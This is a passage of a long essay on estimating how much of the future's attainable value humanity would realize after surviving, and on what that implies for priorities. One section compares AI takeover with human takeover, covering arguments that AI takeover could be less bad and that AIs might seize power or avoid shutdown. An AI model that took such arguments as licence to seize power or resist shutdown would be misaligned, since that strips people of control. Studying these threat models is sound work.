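A 10% chance of a cruel ruler could outweigh the value of all the other outcomes. If a cruel ruler's future is worth −1 and other rulers' futures are worth 0.1 on average, the expected value is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 1, or −0.01. But if the cruel ruler spends only a tenth of all resources on cruelty and wastes the rest, that future is worth −0.1 and the expected value is 0.08. Whether the expected value is positive or negative depends on how much of the universe a cruel ruler would want to fill with suffering,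 which Habryka and his critics dispute.

Even if Habryka is right, F could be low. He compares a dictator's future with an empty universe or one shaped by inhuman values. A future can be much better than either of these and still realize only a small share of attainable value.

### What an AI takeover might be worth

Many people who work on AI risk assume that a misaligned AI would create almost nothing of value. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* predicts that the future would probably be much less good even if the AI let humans live. Habryka also thinks most AI systems would end up with values very far from ours. He would rather see a human dictator's considered values shape the future than those of a current language model acting on its own.

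MacAskill points out that this is a judgment about quality. An AI that took over would probably build a growing civilization, so takeover is bad for the long run only if that civilization would be worse than a human one. He suspects most readers will think it would be worse. But someone who thinks we can't predict how good different human futures would be should explain how they can predict that an AI civilization would be worse.

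Tom Davidson argues for the opposite ranking in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025). Evolution rewarded our ancestors for being selfish when they could get away with it, whereas AI developers try to reward only good behavior and can watch their systems far more closely than a society can watch its members. Davidson found the models of early 2025 kinder and more honest than most people, and expects future AIs to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would.

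However, the AIs that matter here are the ones that seize power, and these are probably worse than average. Davidson explains why this could reverse the ranking. Suppose we score people's values, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. AIs' values are better on average, at 1, but we know much less about them, so their standard deviation is 3. If the scores follow a bell curve and only those who score below −1 seize power, the humans who do so average about −1.5 and the AIs about −2.8.

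Davidson doubts that bad values are the main reason for seizing power. An AI with good goals might take over because its training failed to make it cooperative and law-abiding. If only some takeovers come from humans or AIs that score below −1, and the rest come from those with typical values, the result depends on the size of the first group. Under the invented numbers above, AI takeover is less bad than human takeover as long as that group accounts for fewer than about 44% of takeovers.

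He also thinks AIs are less likely to act out of revenge or sadism. An AI able to take over would have to be extremely competent, so it should be less likely to make huge mistakes, for example in handling threats. A human ruler who followed AI advice could do equally well, though. But developers increasingly train AIs on automated tasks that reward getting things done. Such AIs might waste large parts of the future, though Davidson expects them to create a lot of value anyway. Overall, he leans toward thinking AI takeover would be less bad, but he gives no numerical estimate for either outcome.

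In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one reader drew the opposite conclusion from its arguments, that human takeover would be better in expectation. The user evhub thinks Davidson would be right if developers stuck to training on human text with a little feedback, but expects them to rely much more on rewarding results, which makes an AI's values harder to control. Another commenter notes that AIs trained this way often learn goals their trainers didn't intend, such as one that learned to spot the rulers in medical photographs instead of tumors. The same commenter adds that people living under a dictator might someday get a better government, which extinction would rule out.

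The value of preventing an AI takeover also depends on which takeovers we could prevent. One reply to Davidson argues that alignment work mostly affects the close calls, where developers barely succeed or barely fail at aligning an AI. An AI from a near miss is more likely to have kept some human values than one from a complete failure, so preventing its takeover achieves less.

There are also reasons to think that a future controlled by misaligned AIs could have appreciable value. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, expects that such AIs will probably be conscious and share many human moral concepts, and he is happy to give them some control of the future, as he would human children. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* holds that AIs able to invent new technology would have rich inner lives, though perhaps very different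 from ours. Consciousness would make a value of almost exactly zero less likely, though it wouldn't be enough to make the future good.

If AIs were in charge and wanted most of the universe for themselves, they might still spare some for us. According to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, this would take so small a share of their resources that even slight concern for humanity could be enough. If they left us the Milky Way, that could be close to the best feasible future on an easily satisfied view, provided the AIs caused little suffering elsewhere. On a linear view, the Milky Way is one 20-billionth of the total, so this would count as not surviving unless the AIs used the other galaxies well.

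The existing estimates are about suffering. Tomasik's *Summary of My Beliefs and Values on Big Questions* gives a 52% probability that human-controlled AGI would result in less suffering in expectation than uncontrolled AGI. That is close to having no opinion, and Tomasik calls most of his figures quick intuitive guesses. Stafforini's *My beliefs, updated* gives 5% on almost the same question, although he is estimating what he would believe after ten more years of thought.

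We can't tell from either figure which future would be more valuable overall. An AI that filled the universe with unconscious machines would cause no suffering and create nothing good. Tomasik would probably rate this future highly, because 90% of his altruistic concern goes to preventing extreme suffering, but on a total view it would be no better than extinction.

### Fixing good-enough values or leaving them open

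If people could make some arrangement permanent, they would have to decide whether to do so now or leave the future open to both progress and decline. MacAskill sees the appeal of acting early. A liberal democrat who leaves the future open risks a fascist takeover later and might think it reckless not to prevent one forever, but a fascist could reason the same way about democracy.

Whether to fix the present arrangement in place or leave things open depends heavily on how good that arrangement is. Suppose that fixing it now leads to a future worth v, while leaving things open has a probability p of leading to a future worth 0.9 and otherwise leads to one worth nothing. Leaving things open is better when p is greater than v/0.9. That threshold is about 11% if v is 0.1 and about 89% if v is 0.8.

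People with different theories of value should therefore disagree about when to fix the future. On a linear view, fixing today's values would probably achieve only a small share of the attainable value, so waiting risks little. On an easily satisfied view, a stable and decent world may already be nearly ideal, and drift is mostly a threat. Waiting is also riskier if drift can lead to futures worse than extinction. If the failures are worth −0.2 on average instead of 0, waiting has to succeed 27% of the time to match a fixed future worth 0.1.

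A society could also fix only a few protections and leave the rest open. Suppose an open future has a 20% chance of being worth 0.9, a 70% chance of being worth 0.05, and a 10% chance of being worth −0.5. Its expected value is 0.165. A permanent ban on cruelty that raised the worst outcome to 0 would increase this to 0.215. But someone would have to enforce the ban, and might use that power to take over. If a takeover made the future worth 0, the ban would still raise the expected value as long as it added less than about a 23% chance of a takeover.

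MacAskill warns that even minimal norms could lead step by step to a much more thorough lock-in. His proposals for keeping options open include preventing autocracy, slowing the transition to superintelligence, and making explicitly temporary commitments. An end date helps only if the people in charge can't extend it, which they might do through lock-in escape velocity.

Staying open also assumes that people will keep the power to change course, and whether they should is contested. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems, and that leaders at Meta and OpenAI reject this view. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario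 Amodei, as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he favors surrendering free will.

In the discussion of *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, two commenters consider how a person who can rewrite their own mind might stay open to change without drifting. Such a person could try each change for a while, then return to their earlier self, who would decide whether to keep it. Short trials would catch an obvious mistake before it did much damage, but they would miss a slow slide in which each of a million steps looks reasonable and the last version is a psychopath who is content to be one. Catching that slide takes long trials, which give a bad change more time to do harm. A society that reviewed its basic laws this way would have the same problem, and would also have to ensure that whoever held power during the trial gave it back.

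## Can such estimates be disciplined?

Nobody will ever be able to score an estimate of F. A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain on a hundred different days can count how many were wet, and adjust if it rained on 60. The long-run future will happen only once, and today's forecasters will probably die long before anyone knows how it turned out.

Even knowing how the future turned out would give only weak evidence about which estimate was right. Suppose one forecaster gives a best feasible future a 10% chance, another gives it 50%, and both think the only alternative is a worthless future. An observer in the far future, who knows the correct moral view, sees that the future was worthless. That outcome was 1.8 times as likely on the first forecaster's view (90%) as on the second's (50%). If the observer initially thought the two forecasters were equally likely to be right, they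 should now give the first a 64% chance of being right.

Forecasters usually start from a reference class, a set of similar past cases, but we know of no other civilization that has built advanced AI. Only partial comparisons are available. The long rise in living standards suggests a higher estimate, while the record of societies that committed great wrongs without noticing suggests a lower one.

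Such estimates can be unstable. MacAskill's own rose from under 1% to near 10% without any new data. People can reasonably change their minds that much, but they shouldn't expect to do it often. Someone's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, because otherwise they already have a reason to change it. If their estimate is 1% and no later estimate can be negative, they can give at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching 10%. A tenfold rise is therefore either a fairly rare event or a sign that the earlier estimate gave too little weight to arguments its author hadn't yet heard.

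### When people agree on every fact

F combines predictions about what will happen with judgments about what is good, so two people can disagree about F without disagreeing about any event. Suppose Ana and Ben assign the same probability to every possible future. Both think a best feasible future contains 100 units of happiness and no suffering, and both expect the future, given survival, to contain an average of 11 units of happiness and 1 of suffering. Ana weighs happiness and suffering equally, so she puts F at (11 − 1)/100, or 10%. Ben thinks a unit of suffering matters ten times as much as a unit of happiness, so he puts F at (11 − 10)/100, or 1%.

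No evidence about the future could bring these estimates closer together. MacAskill tentatively favors weights for suffering of four to ten times. In this example, F falls from 7% at a weight of four to 1% at a weight of ten, and it would be negative at a weight of twelve.

Ana and Ben could at least publish their forecast and their weights separately. Readers could then criticize the forecast of 11 units and 1 unit without having to accept the weights, and could apply their own. Similarly, a forecaster could give one figure for a linear view and another for a view with a low ceiling, and let readers decide how to put the two views on a common scale.

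### Splitting the estimate into parts

The factual side of an estimate becomes easier to examine if we split it up. Suppose someone divides the futures after survival into those settled by bargaining, those shaped by competition and those fixed early by a few people or AIs. They give these probabilities of 50%, 20% and 30%, and average values of 20%, 5% and 5%. F is then

0.5 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% + 0.3 × 5% = 12.5%.

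These numbers are invented, but we can see from the layout where an error would matter. Bargaining accounts for 10 of the 12.5 points, while doubling the value of competitive futures would add only one point. MacAskill and Taylor similarly used their timelines model to trace most of their disagreement to a single row about who has good-enough values.

Splitting an estimate into parts can also distort it, especially when the parts are conditions that must all hold. People tend to avoid giving any single condition an extreme probability, so a longer list produces a lower estimate. Someone who gives each condition 80% gets 33% overall with five conditions and 11% with ten.

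*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest, surveyed 42 people using both approaches. It asked them directly how likely an out-of-control AI was to cause a catastrophe if anyone built artificial general intelligence, and also had them estimate the probability of each of six steps leading to that outcome. The average answers for the steps multiply to 18.7%, while the average direct answer was 23.2%. Among the 14 people who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. The gaps are small by the standards of this subject, but the direct answer was higher both times. The steps may have left out some routes to catastrophe, or people may have set each probability a little too low.

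### Gambles and consistency checks

Since gambles define the scale for F, they can also test whether people mean the percentages they give. Someone who puts F at 5% should judge a 10% chance of a best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, better than whatever future survival will bring. If they judge the gamble better only once the chance reaches 40%, that judgment implies an F of 40%.

They then have to give up one of the two answers, and the method has no rule for choosing which. Nobody has experience with gambles of this kind, and MacAskill and Moorhouse rejected their own intuition about one such gamble.

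Another check is whether a person's estimates are consistent with each other. The Forecasting Research Institute ran this check for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. Forecasters gave the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, the probability of some nearer event, and the probability of catastrophe if that event happened. These answers imply a probability of catastrophe if the event doesn't happen, and if that number is below zero, the answers are inconsistent.

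Six of the 647 sets of answers still failed the consistency check after the researchers asked for revisions. The researchers dropped those and seven more that implied a probability of exactly 0% or 100%, which they took to be mistakes. About 98% of the sets passed, but the typical forecasts of the two opposing groups were still more than a hundredfold apart at the end of the study, so consistency evidently doesn't bring people to the same answer.

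The check is even weaker for F, because the value of a future can be negative. Suppose someone puts F at 5% but also sees a 20% chance of a worldwide agreement on how to use space, after which the future would be worth 40%. That chance contributes 8 percentage points to F, so the futures without an agreement must average −3.75%. A negative probability would be a contradiction, but a negative value only means that the person must expect those futures to be worse than extinction on average. Many people would probably revise their figures on noticing this, but a pessimist could accept it.

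### Ranges, and what averages hide

A range such as "5% to 10%" can show either how much the value of the future could vary or how unsure the forecaster is about the average. Forecasters could avoid this ambiguity by publishing a full distribution of outcomes and stating separately how far they expect their average to move if they keep thinking.

A distribution also shows what happens when we pool opinions. Suppose five people put F at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 80%. Their mean is about 19%, their median is 5%, and their geometric mean (the fifth root of their product) is about 3.3%. The mean is nearly six times the geometric mean, and the 80% estimate accounts for most of the mean.

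*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* argues that "means are misleading" when an outcome depends on several steps and each could be off by orders of magnitude. Suppose four things must all go right for a near-best future, and each has a probability of either 90% or 1%, with even odds between the two. The average probability for each step is 45.5%, and multiplying four of these gives about 4.3%. But all four probabilities are 90% in only one of the sixteen equally likely combinations, where the chance of a near-best future is 66%. In the other fifteen it is below 1%, so the 4.3% average is not close to the chance in any combination.

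The essay combines the whole spread of survey answers for each step and gets a best estimate of 1.6% for catastrophe, far below the 18.7% from multiplying averages. It concludes that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is under 3%. That can be true and the average can still be right. In the four-step example, someone betting on a near-best future should still treat its chance as 4.3%, and F is by definition an average. But the average doesn't show how much we could learn by finding out which situation we are in.

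The result also depends on treating the steps as independent. If one underlying fact, such as how well people reason together, made all four probabilities high or all four low, the average would be about 33% instead of 4.3%.

Averages of ratios need even more care. MacAskill compares how much the world would gain from perfecting the future, given survival, with how much it would gain from making survival certain. For his three illustrative pairs of S and F, the first gain is 36, 361 and 9,801 times the second. He notes that the expected ratio could exceed a person's median estimate if that person gives the extreme cases some weight. With equal weight on all three, the average ratio is about 3,400. But someone choosing between the two goals should average each gain before comparing them. The average gains are 0.868 and 0.0075, a ratio of about 115.

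### Tying the estimate to nearer events

Even if the long run gives no feedback on these estimates, events in the next few years might. A forecaster could say in advance which developments would change their estimate, and by how much. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried this with the risk that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. In its main study, "existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. This question is narrower than the one about F, because a rich but mediocre future doesn't count as a catastrophe.

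Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics for eight weeks in the spring of 2023. The worried participants were specialists, and nine of the skeptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records of forecasting on shorter-term questions. They read background material, argued on a forum and held video calls in which each had to summarize the other side's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

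Their views hardly moved. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said this was because of how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring, not because of anything the skeptics had said. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could describe the other's arguments well.

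The participants also looked for "cruxes", events by 2030 that would shift their forecasts. The best one for narrowing the gap between forecasts was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For one typical pair, 22.7 percentage points apart, a positive finding would widen the gap to about 30 points and a negative one would narrow it to about 19. Given how likely the pair thought each result was, the expected gap would shrink by only about 5%. Most of that reduction would come from the worried person lowering their forecast after a negative finding.

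The groups were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and included a halving of the population or a collapse in wellbeing. The medians were then 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the worried group. Much of the original disagreement was therefore about timing and which outcomes counted. Estimates of F could differ for similar reasons, for example if one person imagines the next few centuries and another imagines billions of years.

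The worried participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics doubted that such arguments help predict the future, and this difference is harder to remove. The case for a low F consists almost entirely of such arguments, so a reader's estimate could depend more on their general attitude toward them than on any particular premise.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a way of finding better cruxes. They interviewed 21 specialists and three superforecasters about which events would change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and what they would believe about AI-caused extinction afterward. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, the amount by which learning the answer should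 change a forecast on average. A question scores low if it asks about an event that would change forecasts a lot but almost certainly won't happen.

For events due by 2030, the questions from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting websites. The best question, about AI causing large numbers of deaths and governments responding badly, still had only 6.34% of the value of learning for certain whether extinction would happen. The best popular question had 0.28%. These results come from eight people who made difficult judgments quickly, so the exact figures could easily change with a larger group.

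Nobody has run such a study on F. In a hypothetical one, a forecaster might see a 10% chance of a binding treaty on space resources by 2040, and put F at 15% with the treaty and 7% without it, which makes F 7.8% today. In 2040, anyone will be able to test the 10% by checking whether there is a treaty. But no event will ever test the 15% and the 7%, which are the disputed part of the forecast.

### How checkable forecasts went wrong

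Forecasts that people can check are a useful comparison, because we would expect them to be better than these estimates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

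The largest errors were about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, over a thousand published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. AI won its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, but Rosenberg and colleagues report that in an earlier Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters had expected this in 2035 and experts in 2030.

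Todd also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. He gives two reasons for his early mistakes. After progress sped up in 2024, he placed many forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved.

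Some forecasts were accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly right, and the medians for several other tests were close. The main exception was a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 points too low. Todd was right that AI would have little effect on overall growth and employment by now, but he was probably too optimistic about AI companies' revenue.

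Even scoring a forecast can be difficult. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) revisits its author's January 2026 prediction that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After AI proved dozens of obscure theorems, the author decided that the prediction had failed, then found on closer inspection that the answer was less clear. People would have much more trouble agreeing on whether the world had realized a tenth of its attainable value than on whether a one-year forecast about journal papers came true.

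This weakens the hope of getting a good estimate of F by asking many people and averaging their answers. In Todd's comparison, most groups erred in the same direction, so their errors didn't cancel out. Todd improved because he could see his errors within months, which nobody estimating F can do. None of this shows whether estimates of F are too high or too low, since faster AI progress could make the future better or worse.

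### Whether to give a number at all

All these methods assume that people should settle on some number, which several philosophers dispute. Hilary Greaves uses the term "complex cluelessness" for cases where we have some reasons to think that one act will have better long-run effects than another, some reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Estimating F seems to present the same difficulty, because wealth and better advice could improve the future, threats and dictators could ruin it, and it's unclear how much weight to give each.

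Someone in this position might hold a range of values for F instead of a single one. They might think that every value from 1% to 50% fits the evidence equally well. This differs from ordinary uncertainty, in which a person could average over the range to get one number.

Under the maximality rule, an option is acceptable unless some alternative is better according to every probability in the range. Suppose a funder can either raise the chance of survival by one percentage point or make some other improvement worth 0.2% of attainable value. Raising the chance of survival gains 0.01 × F, so it is better only if F is above 20%. A funder who is sure that F lies between 5% and 10% should therefore choose the other improvement, but one whose range runs from 1% to 50% may choose either.

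In *Maximal Cluelessness*, Mogensen argues that this permissiveness threatens many of the priority rankings that effective altruists have proposed. He concludes that we lack a compelling decision theory that gives serious weight to the long run and supports those rankings without understating the depth of our uncertainty.

Anthony DiGiovanni bases a similar argument on what he calls unawareness. Some outcomes haven't occurred to us at all, and some that we can describe, such as "AIs run the world", are too broad for us to say how good they would be. He thinks any exact value for such outcomes would be arbitrary, and he points out that people trying to improve the long run keep discovering considerations that reverse their earlier conclusions.

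A discussion of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival* shows how quickly this can happen. One reader suggests that survival could be bad because wild animals greatly outnumber humans and generally have bad lives. MacAskill replies that digital beings could outnumber wild animals by more than a billion to one in our solar system alone, because the Sun emits about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. The animals would then hardly affect the total. But the reader also warned that the digital beings might suffer, which could make survival bad again.

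DiGiovanni argues that not knowing which way the considerations we haven't thought of point doesn't justify assuming that they cancel out exactly. We may also be more likely to notice possibilities that we find interesting, which would make the ones we know about a biased sample.

The most common reply is that our decisions imply numbers anyway. The funder who chooses to raise the chance of survival has acted as if F were above 20%, so it would be better to state that number openly and let others criticize it. People who refuse to rank their options can also lose out through a series of trades. Someone who can't rank A against B, or B against a slightly worse version of A, might swap A for B and then B for the worse version of A, and end up with something they like less than A.

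The reply is that someone can choose an option without good reason to think it better. A funder who chose by tossing a coin would also have "implied" a number, and a different one if the coin had landed the other way. The person making the trades can avoid the loss by remembering what they gave up and refusing the second swap. Even if consistency did require everyone to have a precise F, it wouldn't determine whether that F should be 2% or 40%.

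Defenders of precise estimates also object that unawareness would make ordinary decisions impossible. We can't list everything that might happen if we eat a sandwich, yet we can still judge whether to eat it. DiGiovanni replies that we understand how sandwiches affect us and have eaten many of them safely, but have no such understanding or experience of the far future. That difference is real but seems to be one of degree. Rosenberg and colleagues note that most evidence on forecasting skill covers periods of up to two years. Over 25 years, experts can still beat a simple extrapolation of past rates on some questions, though they are much less accurate than over short periods. Nobody knows how much of that skill remains after a century, let alone over the billions of years that F covers.

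## What do the estimates imply for priorities?

An unreliable estimate can still guide a decision if every plausible value leads to the same choice. MacAskill's estimate of F matters mainly for choosing between preventing catastrophe and improving the futures in which humanity avoids it. He and Trammell compare the two using a model in Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) to the *Better Futures* essays, and conclude that improving the future deserves at least roughly the same priority as survival.

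### Surviving times Flourishing

The model assumes longtermism, here the view that the best actions are close to the best for the far future. It therefore leaves out everything that happens before 2100. The expected value (EV) of the rest is

P(survival) × EV(future, given survival) + P(no survival) × EV(future, given no survival).

Everything after the plus sign is about zero, because not surviving means locking in a future of roughly zero value. That leaves S × F, which is 8% of the attainable value with MacAskill's illustrative figures of 0.8 for S and 0.1 for F.

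Humanity could also survive this century and die out in a later one. MacAskill and Trammell treat such a future as having about zero value, and assume that nobody today can change the chance of surviving the later centuries. That chance then scales the value of every option equally, so it can't affect which option is best. They also assume that F is positive. Using S × F to judge an action is simplest when raising one factor leaves the other unchanged, an assumption they later drop.

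Suppose we could solve one of the two problems completely. Raising F to 1 increases the expected value from S × F to S, a gain of S(1 − F). Making survival certain increases it to F, a gain of F(1 − S). With the numbers above, the gains are 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so solving the flourishing problem is worth 36 times as much. MacAskill adds that raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every risk to survival, since either change would raise the expected value to 0.1 (0.8 × 0.125 = 1 × 0.1).

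These two gains sum to 0.74, but raising the future's value from 0.08 to a certain 1 is a gain of 0.92. The remaining 0.18 is gained only if both problems are solved. Once F is 1, making survival certain adds 0.2, ten times as much as before. Progress on flourishing therefore makes survival more valuable, and the ratio of 36 holds only at the starting point.

The next table shows smaller improvements. A 1% cut in the risk to survival lowers it from 20% to 19.8%, and a 1% cut in the shortfall in F lowers it from 90% to 89.1%. The last column compares raising the probability of survival by one percentage point with raising F by the same amount.

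| S | F | Gain from a 1% cut in the risk to survival | Gain from a 1% cut in the shortfall in F | Ratio | Ratio per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.00175 | 0.00325 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.0072 | 36 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.000025 | 0.009025 | 361 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.009801 | 9,801 | 99 |

The gains in the last row differ from the published ones. Forethought gives 0.0001 and 0.9801, which are the gains from solving each problem completely. Both are a hundred times too large for a 1% cut, so their ratio is still right.

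MacAskill and Trammell call the range from 1.9 to 9,801 reasonable, lean toward its higher end, and put the overall ratio at around 100. A lower ratio is easy to defend. If we give equal weight to the three pairs in their table (F at 50%, 5% and 1%) and average the gains, solving flourishing is worth 0.736 and solving survival 0.059, a ratio of about 12. If we put only 10% of the weight on the pair with F at 50% and split the rest evenly, the ratio is still only about 47. Survival work gets most of its expected value from the possibility that F is high, so even a small chance of a high F lowers the ratio considerably.

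### How much can anyone do about it?

Working on a very large problem can still be a poor use of effort, so MacAskill and Trammell also consider neglectedness (how few resources the problem gets) and tractability (how much of it extra resources would solve).

If the ratio is 36 and both problems get the same resources, work on flourishing needs to be only 1/36 as tractable as work on survival to do as much good. For example, a project that cuts the risk to survival by 1% adds 0.0002 to expected value. Another project could match that by raising F from 10% to 10.025%. That increase seems small, but nobody can measure whether a project has achieved it. Forethought says that if the case for working on flourishing fails, the reason is probably low tractability.

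Some of the reasons for pessimism are political. People already want to stay alive, so someone working on survival may only need to convince them that the danger is real. Improving the treatment of digital minds requires making people care about a new issue, perhaps against their own interests. A foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for research on AI alignment without anyone's agreement, while rules for space or for AI rights usually need governments to act, often together.

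Today's work on decisions about distant galaxies might be irrelevant, because those decisions may come late in an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. By then, AI systems could do most of the useful thinking. New fields also take years to build. MacAskill and Trammell wrote in August 2025 that the most neglected areas look better if AGI is at least three years away.

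They also give reasons for optimism, starting with the claim that tractability varies less than people expect. If each doubling of resources solves another 10% of a typical problem, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same 10%. A problem ten times more tractable would be solved after one doubling. Most problems that people can work on probably fall between these extremes.

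Ignorance can also raise the expected tractability. If there is a 10% chance that an unexplored area is as tractable as survival work, its expected tractability is at least a tenth that of survival work, well above 1/36, provided the effort does no harm. But an effort that has a 55% chance of helping and a 45% chance of doing equal harm achieves on average only a tenth of what it would if it were sure to help. People who think we are clueless about long-run effects would put the odds even closer to 50–50.

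MacAskill and Trammell find the history of AI safety more persuasive. A decade earlier, they were very skeptical that anyone could do much about AI takeover, and there were only a couple of places to work on it or donate to. Research and new organizations then made the area tractable. They hope to repeat this by starting with small versions of later problems. Rules for asteroid mining, for example, could set precedents for the ownership of star systems. The history of AI safety is encouraging, but people are less likely to think of areas that failed to develop when they look for examples.

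### Combining the three factors

On neglectedness, Forethought points to how much people would pay to survive. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, cutting the risk of a catastrophe that would kill all Americans by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10,000 per person, or more than $3 trillion in total. Nobody expects the government to spend that much, but some of this demand should turn into funding as the risks become clearer. There is almost no such demand for putting other galaxies to good use.

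MacAskill and Trammell guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival and 10 to 100 times less tractable, and they say that these factors roughly cancel out. But if they do, and the scales differ by a factor of about 100, flourishing should be about 100 times as good an investment as survival, not just in the same range. The extremes of both guesses give a range of 10 to 1,000 times. If the scales instead differ by the factor of 12 calculated above, the range is 1.2 to 120 times.

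Their conclusion is thus much more cautious than their numbers alone would suggest. That seems wise, since tractability could easily be lower than they guess. Public indifference also affects the calculation twice, because it makes the work both neglected and difficult. They recommend a mix of both kinds of work and think personal fit should often decide which one a person chooses.

### Which worlds get saved?

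In 2018, Trammell pointed out that a world that needs saving from a catastrophe is probably badly run in other ways too.

Forethought illustrates this with two equally likely kinds of world. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and will realize 19% of its attainable value if it survives. A badly run world has a 38% risk and will realize 1%. The average risk is 20% and the average value is 10%. But if we prevent a catastrophe, the chance that we are in the badly run world is 0.38/(0.38 + 0.02), or 95%. The future we have saved is worth only 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19%, or 1.9%, on average.

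The comparison changes more than this suggests. In the example, making survival certain in both worlds adds only 0.0038 to the expected value, while making every surviving future perfect adds about 0.70, which is about 185 times as much rather than 36 times.

However, the example assumes that all catastrophes are equally preventable, and badly run worlds may also be harder to save. If our efforts prevent 10% of catastrophes in well-run worlds but only 1% in badly run ones, the futures we save are worth about 7.2% on average, which removes most of the effect.

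MacAskill and Trammell also mention a counterargument. Much more efficient AI algorithms may be possible than anyone has found so far. If so, AI would probably become dangerous more quickly, but a surviving civilization could also create more value with the same computers. Survival might therefore be most valuable in the worlds where it is most at risk. MacAskill and Trammell think the first argument is stronger but call this debatable.

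Preventing human extinction may also matter less because another civilization could take our place. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilization if humans died out but most other mammals survived. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. If these civilizations would be as good as ours on average, preventing human extinction is worth perhaps 75% less than it would be if no one replaced us. This discount doesn't apply to preventing AI takeover, because the AI would probably occupy the space itself.

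### What if survival is unlikely?

Some people think an 80% chance of survival is far too optimistic. The next table is a new calculation of how much more there is to gain from solving flourishing than from solving survival under different estimates.

| Chance of survival (S) | F = 1% | F = 5% | F = 10% | F = 25% | F = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1,881 | 361 | 171 | 57 | 19 |
| 80% | 396 | 76 | 36 | 12 | 4 |
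| 50% | 99 | 19 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| 20% | 25 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 5.2 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

The ratio is above 1 whenever S is larger than F. Someone who puts F at 10% can therefore be very pessimistic about survival and still think that flourishing is the larger problem. But at S = 20% the advantage is only about twofold, and it would disappear if work on flourishing were about half as tractable as work on survival.

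Improving the futures in which humanity survives is also likely to be less tractable when survival is unlikely. Such work matters only if humanity survives, so at S = 5% it has a 95% chance of achieving nothing. The surviving futures would also be unusual. For example, a war might have destroyed the data centers, or a government might have seized control of all AI development. Such events could undo earlier progress, and current trends would be a poor guide to what came next.

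It would even be hard to know which changes would help. Shifting power from AI companies to governments, for example, might be good if humanity survived because governments acted unusually wisely, but bad if it survived because they blundered into a war that happened to stop AI development. We don't have to plan for such different cases if survival is likely.

Someone pessimistic about survival could still favor work on flourishing in some circumstances. Because the expected value is S × F, doubling F is as good as doubling S, however small S is. Survival might also depend on luck that changes little else, such as one training run happening to produce a safe AI. The world afterward would be fairly ordinary, and plans made today could still work.

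Another response is to secure survival first and improve the future later. Robi Rahman defends this order in Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025), a page of comments from an Effective Altruism Forum debate, because he expects new technologies to be most dangerous in their early years. But he notes, as a problem for his own argument, that the arrival of superintelligence may also be when people settle which values will shape the future. A leader who already has an army may also be able to seize power with AI that is less capable than an AI would have to be to seize power alone, so there may be little time for delay.

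### If F is negative or badly estimated

If F is negative, work to make survival more likely is harmful. With S at 80% and F at −5%, making survival certain lowers the expected value from −0.04 to −0.05, while making every surviving future perfect would raise it from −0.04 to 0.80. A negative F therefore strengthens the case for improving the future, though the most urgent task might be to prevent terrible outcomes rather than to aim for the best ones.

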